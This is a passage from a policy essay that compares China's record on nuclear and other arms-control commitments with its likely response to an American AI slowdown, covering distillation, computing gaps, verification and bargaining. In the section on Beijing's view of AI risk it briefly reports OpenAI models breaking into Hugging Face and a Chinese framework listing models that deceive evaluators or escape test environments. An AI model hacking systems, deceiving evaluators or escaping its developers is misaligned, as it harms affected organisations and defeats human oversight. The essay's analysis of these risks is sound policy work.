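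His later work gave more weight to contact with other states. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, asked why a state might cooperate when cooperation did not serve its material power, and studied Chinese diplomats in security institutions from 1980 to 2000. He distinguished three processes. Newcomers to an institution may copy how others behave, or they may be persuaded and change their minds. In the third, which he called social influence, a state conforms to win approval or escape disapproval without changing its private beliefs.

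The last stage of the test-ban talks looks like social influence. In December 1995 China opposed a UN resolution urging a halt to testing, and after France's last test in January 1996 it was the only country still testing. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which lie near Lop Nor, formally protested. In early July President Jiang Zemin said he understood their concern, though he denied that the tests had done any harm. When China announced its moratorium at the end of that month, it said the decision was partly a response to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons.

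Gill and Medeiros found that the foreign ministry had argued inside the government that China's image as a responsible great power was at stake. It also expected the ban to encourage American and Russian disarmament and help keep the peace needed for economic growth. The leadership accepted these arguments over the military's objections. China publicly justified signing in terms of national interests, with little sign of a new belief in shared security, so it was probably not persuaded in Johnston's sense.

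China's record on missile exports supports the same explanation. *China's approach towards post-cold war multilateral arms control*, a University of Waikato thesis, compares four cases from 1990 to 1996: the NPT, the test ban, the missile export rules and the disputed Spratly Islands. It finds that China moved from free-riding in the 1980s towards real compromise, but moved least on missile exports, even though following those rules would have weakened it least militarily. The thesis explains that the rules had never become a global norm, so the pressure on China came mainly from the United States.

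China has still acted alone when it had enough reason to. Twice in 1996 it held a nuclear test when no other country was still testing. It is also the only one of the five recognised nuclear powers that has never declared an end to making fissile material for weapons. Refusing the satellite pledge was easier, because Russia refused too.

### Pressure and payment

Exports provide the best evidence that outside pressure worked. Japanese aid may also have had some effect on testing. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China had cancelled a test planned for autumn 1995 to avoid losing more Japanese money. After China stopped testing and signed the test ban, the two governments began negotiating about $5.3 billion in loans, and in March 1997 Japan said it would restore its grants. But China had finished its programme first, so the aid can at most have affected the timing.

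The Waikato thesis comes to a similar conclusion. It found that economic interests played a role in all four of its cases, but that China made no substantial concession on anything its leaders considered vital to their security.

Money could also work against restraint. In 1988 China sold about 35 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia. By one former official's account, the foreign ministry worried about the effect on relations with Washington and Moscow and tried to change the deal slightly, but senior leaders overruled it because they feared losing such a lucrative sale.

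Pressure sometimes made China less cooperative. According to the thesis, Deng Xiaoping and other leaders had begun to hold back missile sales in 1988 and early 1989 after the Americans raised the matter, but this goodwill disappeared when Western governments imposed sanctions over Tiananmen. The first Trump administration's attempt in 2020 to shame China into three-way talks also failed. Wu (2025) argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* that such coercion confirms Beijing's belief that arms control is a political tool.

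### Fear of being locked in

Wu traces that belief to China's early experience with nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, Washington and Moscow each feared a surprise attack, and a government that expects to be attacked has a reason to strike first even if nobody wants a war. Hotlines and warnings of missile launches reduced the danger for both. But China's leaders had faced American nuclear threats during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan, and a Soviet threat in 1969. They saw the 1963 test ban as an attempt to stop them from building a bomb. Later proposals confirmed their view that the superpowers would run all the tests they needed and then write rules for everyone else.

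This experience lies behind the Chinese arms control tradition that Wu describes, which puts capability and secrecy first. That tradition explains more of the cases in the table than any other single factor. China refused a treaty on warheads, which would have locked in its inferiority, and one on medium-range missiles, which would have taken away its best weapons. It accepted the NPT, which left its arsenal alone and stopped other countries from catching up. It also accepted the biological weapons ban, which had no inspectors, and the chemical weapons ban, whose inspections did not cover nuclear forces.

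The test ban is again the exception. China signed it even though, as Wu himself writes, it locked the country's programme at a low technical level, especially in warhead reliability and the design of new warheads. Satellites are a smaller exception, since the American pledge would have left China's proven weapon in place and revealed nothing about its forces. Chinese diplomats answer that it would also have left the Americans free to put weapons in orbit.

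Wu does not think the tradition is permanent. Like Rust, he thinks China may do more to reduce nuclear risks once it is more confident of surviving a first strike. But China suspended nuclear talks in July 2024, after it had built most of its new silos. Wu's explanation is that planners still worry about future American missile defences and weapons aimed at their missiles. That may be true, but it makes his prediction hard to test, because planners will probably always have some new American weapon to worry about.

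### Why doctrine does not explain the growth since 2020

The list leaves out doctrine, the belief that a few surviving weapons are enough, which many accounts use to explain China's small arsenal. Doctrine cannot by itself explain why the arsenal has since grown so much, because the doctrine has not changed. The white paper of November 2025, as published by China Daily, still describes a force at "the minimum level" and calls China's nuclear policy the most stable and predictable of any nuclear power's. Yet by Wu's figures the stockpile had more than doubled over the previous decade.

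Defenders of minimum deterrence can reply that the minimum was never a fixed number and rises as American defences improve. But then the doctrine fits 200 warheads or 1,000, and the explanation is whatever changed China's estimate of how many it needs, whether American weapons or Xi Jinping's ambitions.

### Combining the explanations

No single explanation covers every case, but two conditions together come close. China has accepted a ban when its leaders thought they could do without the activity and refusing would have meant losing standing, trade or technology. Both conditions held for the NPT and, less clearly, for the test ban. The first was not met for medium-range missiles and warheads. China could do without anti-satellite tests, but it lost little by refusing to ban them.

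This combination fits all twelve cases, but that is weak evidence for it, because the rule was written after reading them and "could do without" leaves a lot of room for judgement. It would count against the rule if China gave up a weapon that it was still building and thought it needed, or if China held out alone against a ban on something it had abandoned, even though doing so harmed its interests.

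Neither condition mentions what rivals gave up, but their example may have mattered indirectly. The Waikato thesis argues that the American and Soviet cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s convinced Chinese analysts that nuclear weapons were becoming less important, which helped Beijing scale back its plans and join the test-ban talks. On this evidence, rivals' restraint made joining the talks easier to defend in Beijing. It did not stop the tests already planned, and the thesis argues that worsening relations with Washington made China more determined to finish them.

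### How far the cases can be trusted

Nearly every promise in the table was made between 1984 and 1997. In those years China was opening its economy, seeking Western technology and recovering from its isolation after Tiananmen, and it had finished much of its early weapons work. Four of the five explanations predict that China would join treaties under those conditions. The twelve cases overlap so much that they are closer to one long episode than to separate tests.

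The choice of cases also matters. China joined treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and outer space, which Gill and Medeiros say placed no real limit on its arsenal. Including them would make China look more cooperative but reveal little about its motives. Listing only its refusals would also mislead. In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston (2019) accuses American critics of picking the evidence that suits them. He argues that China's support for international rules varies by subject, and that by 2019 it was no less supportive of the arms control agreements it had joined than in 1997. The later growth of its arsenal broke none of those agreements.

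Johnston also asks the critics what would have happened without engagement. They tend to imagine a United States better prepared to contain China, but he thinks a more hostile China that helped Iran and North Korea get nuclear weapons is just as plausible. Any claim that China exploited a rival's restraint faces the same problem, because it depends on what the rival would otherwise have built.

China's archives are closed, so scholars of the 1990s relied heavily on interviews in Beijing. Foreigners can probably meet diplomats more easily than weapons designers, and diplomats have an interest in saying that concern for China's image drove its decisions. Public statements can also mislead. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* reports that during the Cold War China condemned the arms race in public while privately supporting Western efforts to answer the Soviet build-up, so some of its demands for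 superpower disarmament were not what it most wanted at the time.

The government that made those decisions has also changed. In 2000 Gill and Medeiros described a widening debate in which the foreign ministry could sometimes prevail over the armed forces. Under Xi, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *China's Role in Multilateral Arms Control*, China has abandoned its earlier restraint and is shaping the global security order. If fewer people now influence nuclear policy, other countries' disapproval may carry less weight than it did in 1996, even if China's interests are the same.

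Few cases test whether rivals reciprocate American restraint. Fravel and his co-authors argue that China might. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* rejects this because arms controllers once hoped for the same from the Soviet Union and "it didn't work then". But Washington adopted neither a freeze on building nuclear weapons nor a pledge of no first use, the two policies the article names. When it withdrew its short-range weapons in 1991, Moscow reciprocated within eight days.

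There is also no case in which China gave up something important and its rivals followed, so it is hard to tell how much of its behaviour is particular to China and how much comes from starting behind. Its 1964 offer of no first use came closest. The Soviet Union made the same promise in 1982 while still planning for first use, and the United States has always declined to make it. France offers a partial comparison because it also started late, although it was an American ally. It refused the 1963 test ban treaty, joined the NPT only in 1992 and resumed testing to complete its programme before the comprehensive test ban. Unlike China, it then ratified that ban and cut its arsenal.

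## How an AI slowdown differs from a weapons ban

China has mostly accepted bans on weapons activities that its leaders thought they could do without. AI is harder to do without than nuclear testing, because it earns money and the government wants it in every industry. But Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, so if American companies slowed down, Chinese progress might slow too, even without a decision by the Chinese government.

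### What China would give up

China lost no income when it stopped nuclear testing, whereas AI development earns revenue and serves national plans. Kyle Chan, a specialist on Chinese technology, told a congressional committee that the government's 2017 AI plan and its newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and public services. The most similar weapons case is missile exports, which also made money and where China's promises were least reliable.

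A slowdown would take away only part of this, because it would limit the most capable systems and leave existing ones in use. According to the American bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting on the best models, while China is betting on adoption, scale and putting AI into physical systems. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes how the Chinese bet works. Most Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download and charge little for using them. Wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Most of that could continue without new frontier models.

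Chinese AI companies are also still small. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. Their need for money could speed them up or slow them down. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that a company whose funding depends on growth will release products faster, while one whose computing bills exceed its funds may postpone training.

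### How Chinese developers follow American ones

Fast-following means advancing more cheaply by learning from a leader's models, methods and published results. The best-known way to do this is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company that waits a few months can also buy the same training data for much less and skip experiments that a rival has already shown to fail.

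Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that without fast-following the lag would be 13 to 14 months.

That estimate starts from computing power. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with more computing, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Each equal step in capability requires multiplying computing power by the same factor, and 16 times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The institute then estimated, from scarce evidence such as experiments with the Chinese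 model DeepSeek-R1, that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap, which is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips. ChinaTalk adds a little for the other methods.

Other measures give different gaps. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent on Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes. But votes on everyday answers may miss differences on hard tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that a joint American and British assessment put Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, about six months behind in cyber capabilities. ChinaTalk suspects that the true gap is about two months wider than release dates suggest, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months before releasing them.

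The nuclear record contains nothing like this. China may have benefited from stolen American designs, but its test programme did not depend on continued American testing.

### What an American slowdown would do to China

In round figures, Chinese models are 6.5 months behind the American frontier, measured in months of progress at the American pace before a slowdown. On China's own resources they would be 13 months behind, so fast-following closes half the gap.

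If American labs go at half speed while China's own resources keep improving at the old pace, the American frontier will be at 6 after a year. China's own efforts alone would have brought it from −13 to −1. Fast-following again closes half the gap, here between −1 and 6, which puts Chinese models at 2.5. They have gained nine months of progress in a year instead of twelve, even though Beijing has not ordered a slowdown.

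| If Chinese progress | China after one year | China after two years | China catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not depend on American models | 0.5 months behind | 5.5 months ahead | After 13 months |
| Depends on them for half the distance | 3.5 months behind | 0.5 months behind | After 26 months |
| Depends on them entirely | About 3 months behind | About 3 months behind | Never |

The last row matches an analogy in the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, which compares China to a water-skier who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The middle row is closer to ChinaTalk's estimates and less reassuring, because the American lead shrinks from the first month and China's dependence only doubles the time before it is gone.

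Suppose American labs permanently gave up half their computing power, or one doubling. The lag China would have if it relied only on its own resources would fall from 13 months to 9.75, and its actual lag would fall to about five. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it. If the labs instead kept building but held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might not narrow at all.

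Late 2026 provided a rough test of China's dependence on American inputs. Anthropic said early evidence showed that its new safeguards had cut the amount of data that distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, and on 19 November a new American rule restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Sources told Reuters that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because of the safeguards, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to stretch from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months. The sources are anonymous, and because both measures arrived together, it is hard to tell which did more.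 Still, the delays are what one would expect if China's progress depends heavily on American inputs.

### What could break the arithmetic

Distillation may cover less than half the distance. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers mostly give a model a starting point. The large gains come later, when the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its own attempts. DeepSeek's R1 paper showed that a model can learn to solve such problems reasonably well without any copied reasoning, though less efficiently. If this argument is right, China belongs nearer the table's first row. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) takes a middle position, guessing that distillation cuts the computing needed several-fold but cannot make up for a tenfold shortage.

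The computing gap may also be smaller, or may narrow. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* puts American capacity at only about seven times China's. By the same rule of 3.25 months per doubling, that would leave China nine months behind. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* notes that both countries' chips are spread among many companies. If Beijing pooled its chips in one project and cut the disadvantage from sixteenfold to fourfold, Chinese models would be 6.5 months behind even without copying. A slowdown might also help China get chips. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing by the end of 2027, much of it rented abroad. If American companies needed fewer chips, the chips' owners would look for other customers, and only export rules would keep them from serving Chinese companies.

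The table also assumes that China's own resources improve at a steady pace. Epoch AI expects that companies with the most computing power will increasingly use AI to speed up their research, which would widen the American lead if nobody slowed down. A slowdown that restricted automated research would give up that advantage as well.

### Whether any level of AI is enough

China could ignore most of the American and Soviet nuclear build-up because a few surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack. Whether it could be as relaxed about AI depends on what it wants AI for.

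| Purpose | Is there a level that is enough? | What a follower would do during a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and public services | Probably | Keep going until its models are good enough, then lose interest in the frontier |
| Cyberattack and defence | Only relative to the rival | Try to close the gap, unless both sides accept limits |
| AI that builds better AI | No, if the gains compound | Race, or seek a ban that also binds the leader |

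There are already signs that businesses may not need the best AI. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* found that DeepSeek's V4 model cost less than a comparable OpenAI model in five of seven tests, and suggested that past some threshold buyers may prefer a cheap model that is good enough. Safehouse Briefing's *China Is Learning How to Be Behind* argues that the government is preparing for this by running finished models on Chinese chips, although training them still requires American ones. If China wanted only AI that was good enough, it would have little reason to exploit an American slowdown, but it would also have little reason to stop before reaching its own threshold, so it would look like a late joiner.

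A rival's better AI model can find security weaknesses that an older one missed, so a defender whose models were adequate last year may not be safe this year. And if AI can improve itself, as warheads cannot, a small lead could become a large one before a follower had time to respond.

Some Chinese founders do not accept second place. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade its AI division to distil other companies' models. A Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying could close the gap with the leader but would make it hard to move ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. DeepSeek's chief executive warned in 2024 that unless China became more original it would "forever be a follower". These are businessmen's views, and the Chinese government may be content with less than first place.

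### How dangerous Beijing thinks AI is

Every government that tested a nuclear weapon knew what the weapon could do, but the danger that an AI slowdown is meant to avert has not happened, and governments disagree about how near it is. In September 2026 Chan wrote that Chinese companies are working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, but think it is still a long way from taking off because they have too little computing power and are progressing too slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, forbidden political topics, harm to children and social unrest, and Chinese rules mostly address those.

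On this account, the chip shortage keeps China behind and makes the danger look remote, so Beijing has less reason to see the race as a stag hunt.

Chan also saw signs of change. Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July. That month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. State media covered the attack widely, and a senior cybersecurity official later warned of "extreme loss of control". After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with much stronger hacking abilities, the head of China's main security agency warned that AI-led attacks now threatened critical infrastructure. Poe Zhao points to a new version of a Chinese safety framework, which lists self-improvement, models that deceive their evaluators and models that escape test environments.

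But the framework is only guidance, and much of the alarm is about American models. Fear of a rival's AI could lead China to speed up as easily as to slow down. A Chinese model that escaped its own developers would be a better test of Beijing's views. Such a model may not be far off. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Z.AI's co-founder Jie Tang predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year.

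Beijing also has reason to doubt the motives behind American warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, combined his September call to slow down with proposals to block chip sales to China and stop distillation. Asked about the calls that month, China's foreign ministry complained of "threat narratives" and took no position on any particular way of slowing down. Chinese officials likewise suspected that rivals wrote the 1963 test ban to keep their lead.

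### What could be counted

Seismometers in other countries can detect a large nuclear test. Training an AI model produces no such signal, but it needs chips, buildings and electricity. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that computing power is the most promising thing to check because frontier AI cannot do without it, large clusters of chips are hard to hide, and a government can restrict who gets them. Data and algorithms, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

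*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) examines ten ways to find secret data centres or training runs above an agreed amount of computation. Some need little or no permission from the suspected country, others need access to its sites, and the rest depend on rules about the chips themselves. Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are doing, just as a satellite picture of a silo doesn't show whether it holds a warhead. One side might want proof, for example, that a cluster is only running finished models, not training new ones.

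Specialists disagree about how soon an AI slowdown could be verified. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who question staff and examine hardware in laboratories and data centres could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* says data-centre rules could become verifiable within a few years, after serious investment in special hardware. Both approaches depend on the kind of access China has accepted at chemical plants but never at its nuclear weapons sites.

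Three things would be hard to count even then.

- **Computing in other countries.** In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, planning to carry the finished model home. A count of data centres in China would miss it.
- **Better methods.** Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation behind OpenAI's comparable o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. A limit on computation gets looser as developers learn to do more with less.
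- **Fast-following itself.** Developers can distil R1 with about four billion tokens (fragments of words), a tiny amount of data. An engineer who changes jobs carries ideas that no inspector can see.

### Who would have to stop

Governments owned the bombs and decided whether to test them, but private companies build the most capable AI in both the US and China. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasts American AI, driven by private investment, with Chinese AI, driven by state planning. The contrast is useful but too simple, because Chinese companies also make their own decisions. ByteDance chose to ban distillation, and Moonshot prefers to rent computing abroad.

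Beijing has strong means of control. Companies must register most new public AI models and put them through official tests before release, and when Washington approved sales of an advanced Nvidia chip in January 2026, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it. But as Poe Zhao explains, the binding rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public. The rules can cover the data used to train the model behind that service, but they don't give outside evaluators ongoing access to laboratories. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, may not clearly count as offering a service, and once others have downloaded the weights, nobody can take them back.

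China has promised restraint before on behalf of companies it did not fully control. After the ring magnet sale to Pakistan, Beijing took a year and a half to write export rules for its state-owned nuclear industry. An AI slowdown would need rules for private companies that are trying to catch up, some of them publicly traded.

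## What the record predicts for an AI slowdown

An AI slowdown could happen in three ways. The United States could slow down alone, it could slow down and invite China to follow, or both governments could accept limits that each can verify. China has not yet faced any of these, so predictions have to rely on how it responded when rivals held back on weapons. The five explanations for that conduct lead to different predictions.

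| Explanation | The US slows alone | The US slows and invites China | Both accept limits they can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has finished with the activity | Carries on, as its models are still behind | Declines until its models are good enough | Hurries to finish, then signs |
| China lacks money or technology | Slows only as far as it lacks chips and American models to copy | The same | Accepts a ceiling it cannot yet reach |
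| China dislikes standing alone | Feels little pressure, as nobody has asked it to stop | Feels more pressure, especially if others join | Signs when Washington does |
| Others press or pay it | Carries on, as nobody has offered it anything | Follows if chips or trade come with the invitation | Signs in exchange for chips or trade |
| China fears being locked in | Carries on and narrows the gap | Refuses to freeze an American lead | Signs if the limit lets it catch up and protects its secrets |

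None of the five predicts that China would choose to slow down merely because the United States had. They all allow that China might accept limits that both sides can check, but they disagree about what concessions this would require.

### If the United States slows down alone

The closest case is the American halt to nuclear testing in 1992. China was behind, its designers had work to finish, and the United States stopped without a promise from China to do the same. China tested eight more times and stopped nearly four years after the last American test.

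A delay that long could use up the American lead. By the arithmetic in the previous section, if American labs slowed to half speed, China would catch up after 13 months without help from American models, or after 26 months if copying closed half the gap. For the United States to still be ahead when China stopped, Chinese progress would have to depend almost entirely on American models.

Four years is a rough guide, because it reflects how long Chinese designers needed to finish particular warheads. If Beijing mainly wants AI for factories and hospitals, it may lose interest in frontier AI sooner. If it wants better hacking tools than Washington has, it has no natural stopping point. The closest precedent would then be the ban on medium-range missiles. China stayed outside that ban for more than thirty years while it built a large force of the missiles.

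### If Washington also invites China to follow

In April 2022 the United States gave up destructive anti-satellite tests and asked other countries to do the same. China has not joined in more than four and a half years, although it would have had to give up little. An AI slowdown would require it to give up far more, so an invitation alone should be even less likely to persuade it.

Russia and India also refused to join the satellite pledge, however, so China was not alone. No third country rivals the United States and China in AI, so if the United States slowed down, China would be racing by itself. China was similarly alone in testing nuclear weapons in the first half of 1996, and it announced a halt six months after France's last test. But its nuclear test programme was nearly complete by then, unlike its AI programme now.

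An invitation to slow down might work better if it came with an offer. In 1997 China gave up new nuclear work in Iran in exchange for American nuclear cooperation. Advanced chips are the obvious offer for AI, but they would help Chinese developers go faster, so Washington would have to offer something else or release the chips only under conditions it could check.

### If both accept limits they can check

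China's responses to arms limits with verification have ranged from quick acceptance to consistent refusal. It signed the chemical weapons ban on the day the treaty opened for signature and ratified it on the same day as the United States. It signed the nuclear test ban 32 months after negotiations began. It has never accepted a limit on its nuclear warheads.

An AI agreement could resemble any of these, depending on what it froze. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, so Beijing would see a freeze at present levels as similar to a freeze on warheads. A ban on training models more capable than today's best American ones would let China catch up before it had to stop. China would probably find that limit the easiest to sign, but the United States would lose its whole lead under it.

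The test ban falls between the two, because China signed it even though it stopped the countries at very unequal points. China carried out six tests during the negotiations. If talks on AI took as long, Chinese developers who kept working would have 32 months to make progress before the deadline.

Verifying an AI slowdown would be harder than inspecting chemical plants. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed that inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets together. A large data centre could resemble both the chemical plants that China opens to inspectors and the nuclear sites that it keeps closed to them. They propose instead that a cartel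 of leading states and companies enforce standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware. China might find such standards easier to accept, but they would not slow AI development.

### Would Beijing sign and then cheat?

Some American critics expect China to break an AI agreement, which would be worse than delay. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China favours such agreements because it "intends to cheat". They reason that American institutions would enforce a treaty at home, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. China is also behind in models and chips, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else.

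Dodge and Hochberg take their evidence about China from trade agreements, and their arms control cases are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. China's own arms control record fits their argument only in part. China refused the 2007 invitation to renounce medium-range missiles and refused a limit on warheads, though a government that signed treaties in order to break them would have had reason to accept both. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that other countries would have noticed thousands of forbidden missiles, so cheating was never an option. China's record is worse where checking was weakest. Chinese companies worked around the missile export promises, and Washington suspects China of breaching the bans on biological weapons and nuclear tests. The record supports a narrower claim, that China is most likely to break a promise when nobody can check it.

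Dodge and Hochberg think AI is such a case. One model can do legal work and write fraudulent emails on the same day, with no change that an inspector could count. They would instead deny China chips, rented computing and talent, but that requires the US government to keep track of much the same things. They concede that current enforcement is leaky, citing three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. If tracking is too poor to police a treaty, it is also too poor to police an embargo, although a leaky embargo would not hold American companies back as a leaky treaty would.

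### Why Chinese commentators call it containment

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all called for slower AI development. Beijing did not welcome the calls, though it might have gained if its rivals had slowed down. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who thought the aim was to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications specialist, expected that no company would slow down and thought each only wanted its competitors to.

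Global Times picks experts who agree with its line, and opinion in China is more varied. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang and Sheehan 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes official pushback but finds that Chinese technology and policy specialists are sceptical of a slowdown rather than opposed to it, much as in the United States.

Hostile language has been a poor guide to China's final position. Beijing called the 1963 test ban a fraud and the NPT a collusion, but it later accepted most of what each required, after 23 years for the test ban and 24 for the NPT. Its first reaction was still a fair guide to what it would do during those two decades.

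### Can Washington threaten its way to a deal?

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

China has mostly refused to accept second place in weapons, but the nuclear test ban is an exception. China signed that treaty even though it had run far fewer tests than the United States. It could accept having less test data because it could still build enough reliable warheads to deter an attack. China might also accept second place in AI if its leaders believed that a certain level of capability was enough.

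The record on threats is less encouraging. Medeiros found that threats mostly stopped particular Chinese exports, while incentives changed policy more broadly. The best precedent for Salib's argument is the 1996 ring magnet dispute, when Washington threatened to withhold loan guarantees and won a promise from China. But carrying out the threat would also have hurt American exporters, and Washington accepted the promise without imposing penalties.

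China can also threaten more in return now. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and defence systems. Many saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls, and China later suspended it. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension by only two months, to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund noted that the new date roughly matched the end of the tariff truce between the two countries. A threat to restrict trade over AI would probably put the supply of those minerals at risk.

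Threatening to withhold chips has a different weakness, because Washington has already withheld the best ones. The most advanced processor Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says they are ordering few. Rented computing in other countries matters more to Chinese developers, but the United States restricted that in November. An offer to relax the restrictions might now work better than a threat to add to them.

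### Does reassurance have to come first?

Wu, the Tsinghua specialist, would begin by reassuring China. Writing about nuclear weapons, he recommends that Washington hold back on offensive weapons and missile defences, accept that each country is vulnerable to the other, and help China gain confidence in its ability to retaliate. He also values talks between specialists, which since the mid-1980s have trained Chinese scholars and let missile officers observe international discussions. In 2019 the Pentagon stopped funding talks that mixed officials and outside experts, because official negotiations were making no progress.

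China's decision to join the NPT offers some support for this. It announced the decision less than four years after the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, which Medeiros thinks helped persuade it. But China's isolation after Tiananmen explains the timing at least as well.

An AI slowdown might reassure Beijing more than a promise of good behaviour would. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies a US promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. Such a promise is hard to believe because AI might give the United States far more to gain by breaking it, and because the leaders who made it might change their minds or lose office. For example, a rival can believe the promise if the United States would lose 10 in reputation and gain 5 by breaking it, but not if AI raises the gain to 50.

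Patell and Guest add that an adversary who is unsure whether such an advantage is possible needs less reassurance. A slowdown avoids part of the problem because it delays the capability itself, but the second reason for doubt remains, since a later president could end it. The Trump administration's plan to put interceptors in orbit, three years after the satellite pledge, gives Chinese planners a recent example of how quickly American priorities change.

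If Tong Zhao's explanation of China's nuclear build-up also applied to AI, reassurance would be less promising. If Xi Jinping believes that the United States will try to contain China whatever China does, he might take an American slowdown as proof that China's growing strength was working. Wu and Zhao predict opposite responses to American restraint, and the United States has not tried the kind of restraint on missile defence that could have shown which of them was right.

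### Could the United States slow down anyway?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't because China won't slow down too. The history of weapons supports the claim that China won't slow down if the United States does so alone. It gives much weaker support to the claim that China would refuse negotiated limits that both sides can check.

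The claim that America can't slow down unless China does is also open to question, because it assumes that both countries are racing for the same thing. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story may rest on misconceptions about Chinese priorities, and that technology companies have used it to seek military contracts and lighter regulation. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing along other lines of progress, because of shortages and Beijing's goals. Neither shows that an American slowdown would be safe, since a country with different priorities can still overtake one that stops.

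The size of the lead matters too. President Trump, who rejects a slowdown, said in September that the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps eighteen months. Most measurements put the lead lower. If he is right about one year, American labs could work at half speed for at most two years before China caught up, and for less time if Chinese developers learned from them. Two years is shorter than the delay after 1992, so China would probably not have stopped by then. The case for slowing alone would therefore have to rest on what safety researchers could achieve in that time.

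### How far should the record change someone's mind?

The numbers here are an illustration, not a forecast. Someone might start with even odds that China tends to answer a rival's restraint with its own within about three years. Six of the twelve cases compared earlier are evidence against that tendency: atmospheric tests, the NPT, medium-range missiles, the nuclear tests of the 1990s, long-range warheads and the satellite pledge. The chemical weapons ban is evidence for it. The other five provide little evidence either way, because governments dispute the facts or because China was bargaining or acting for its own reasons.

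Suppose each of the six contrary cases is twice as likely if China does not tend to follow as if it does, and the chemical case is twice as likely if it does. If the cases are independent, the odds against following become 2⁶ ÷ 2, or 32 to 1. But they are not independent, because in most of them China was a weaker power trying to catch up, and many of its decisions date from the same few years. If they all reflect China's position as a weaker power, they amount to a single observation, and the odds are only 2 to 1. Between these extremes, one could count one observation for each of three eras: Mao's rule, the 1980s and 1990s, and the years since 2000.

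The last column also includes a 50% chance that China's conduct on weapons is no evidence of how it would act on AI, in which case the odds stay even.

| How the cases count | Odds against following | Chance that China follows | Chance if the record may not apply to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent observations | 32 to 1 | 3% | 27% |
| One for each of three eras | 8 to 1 | 11% | 31% |
| One correlated pattern | 2 to 1 | 33% | 42% |

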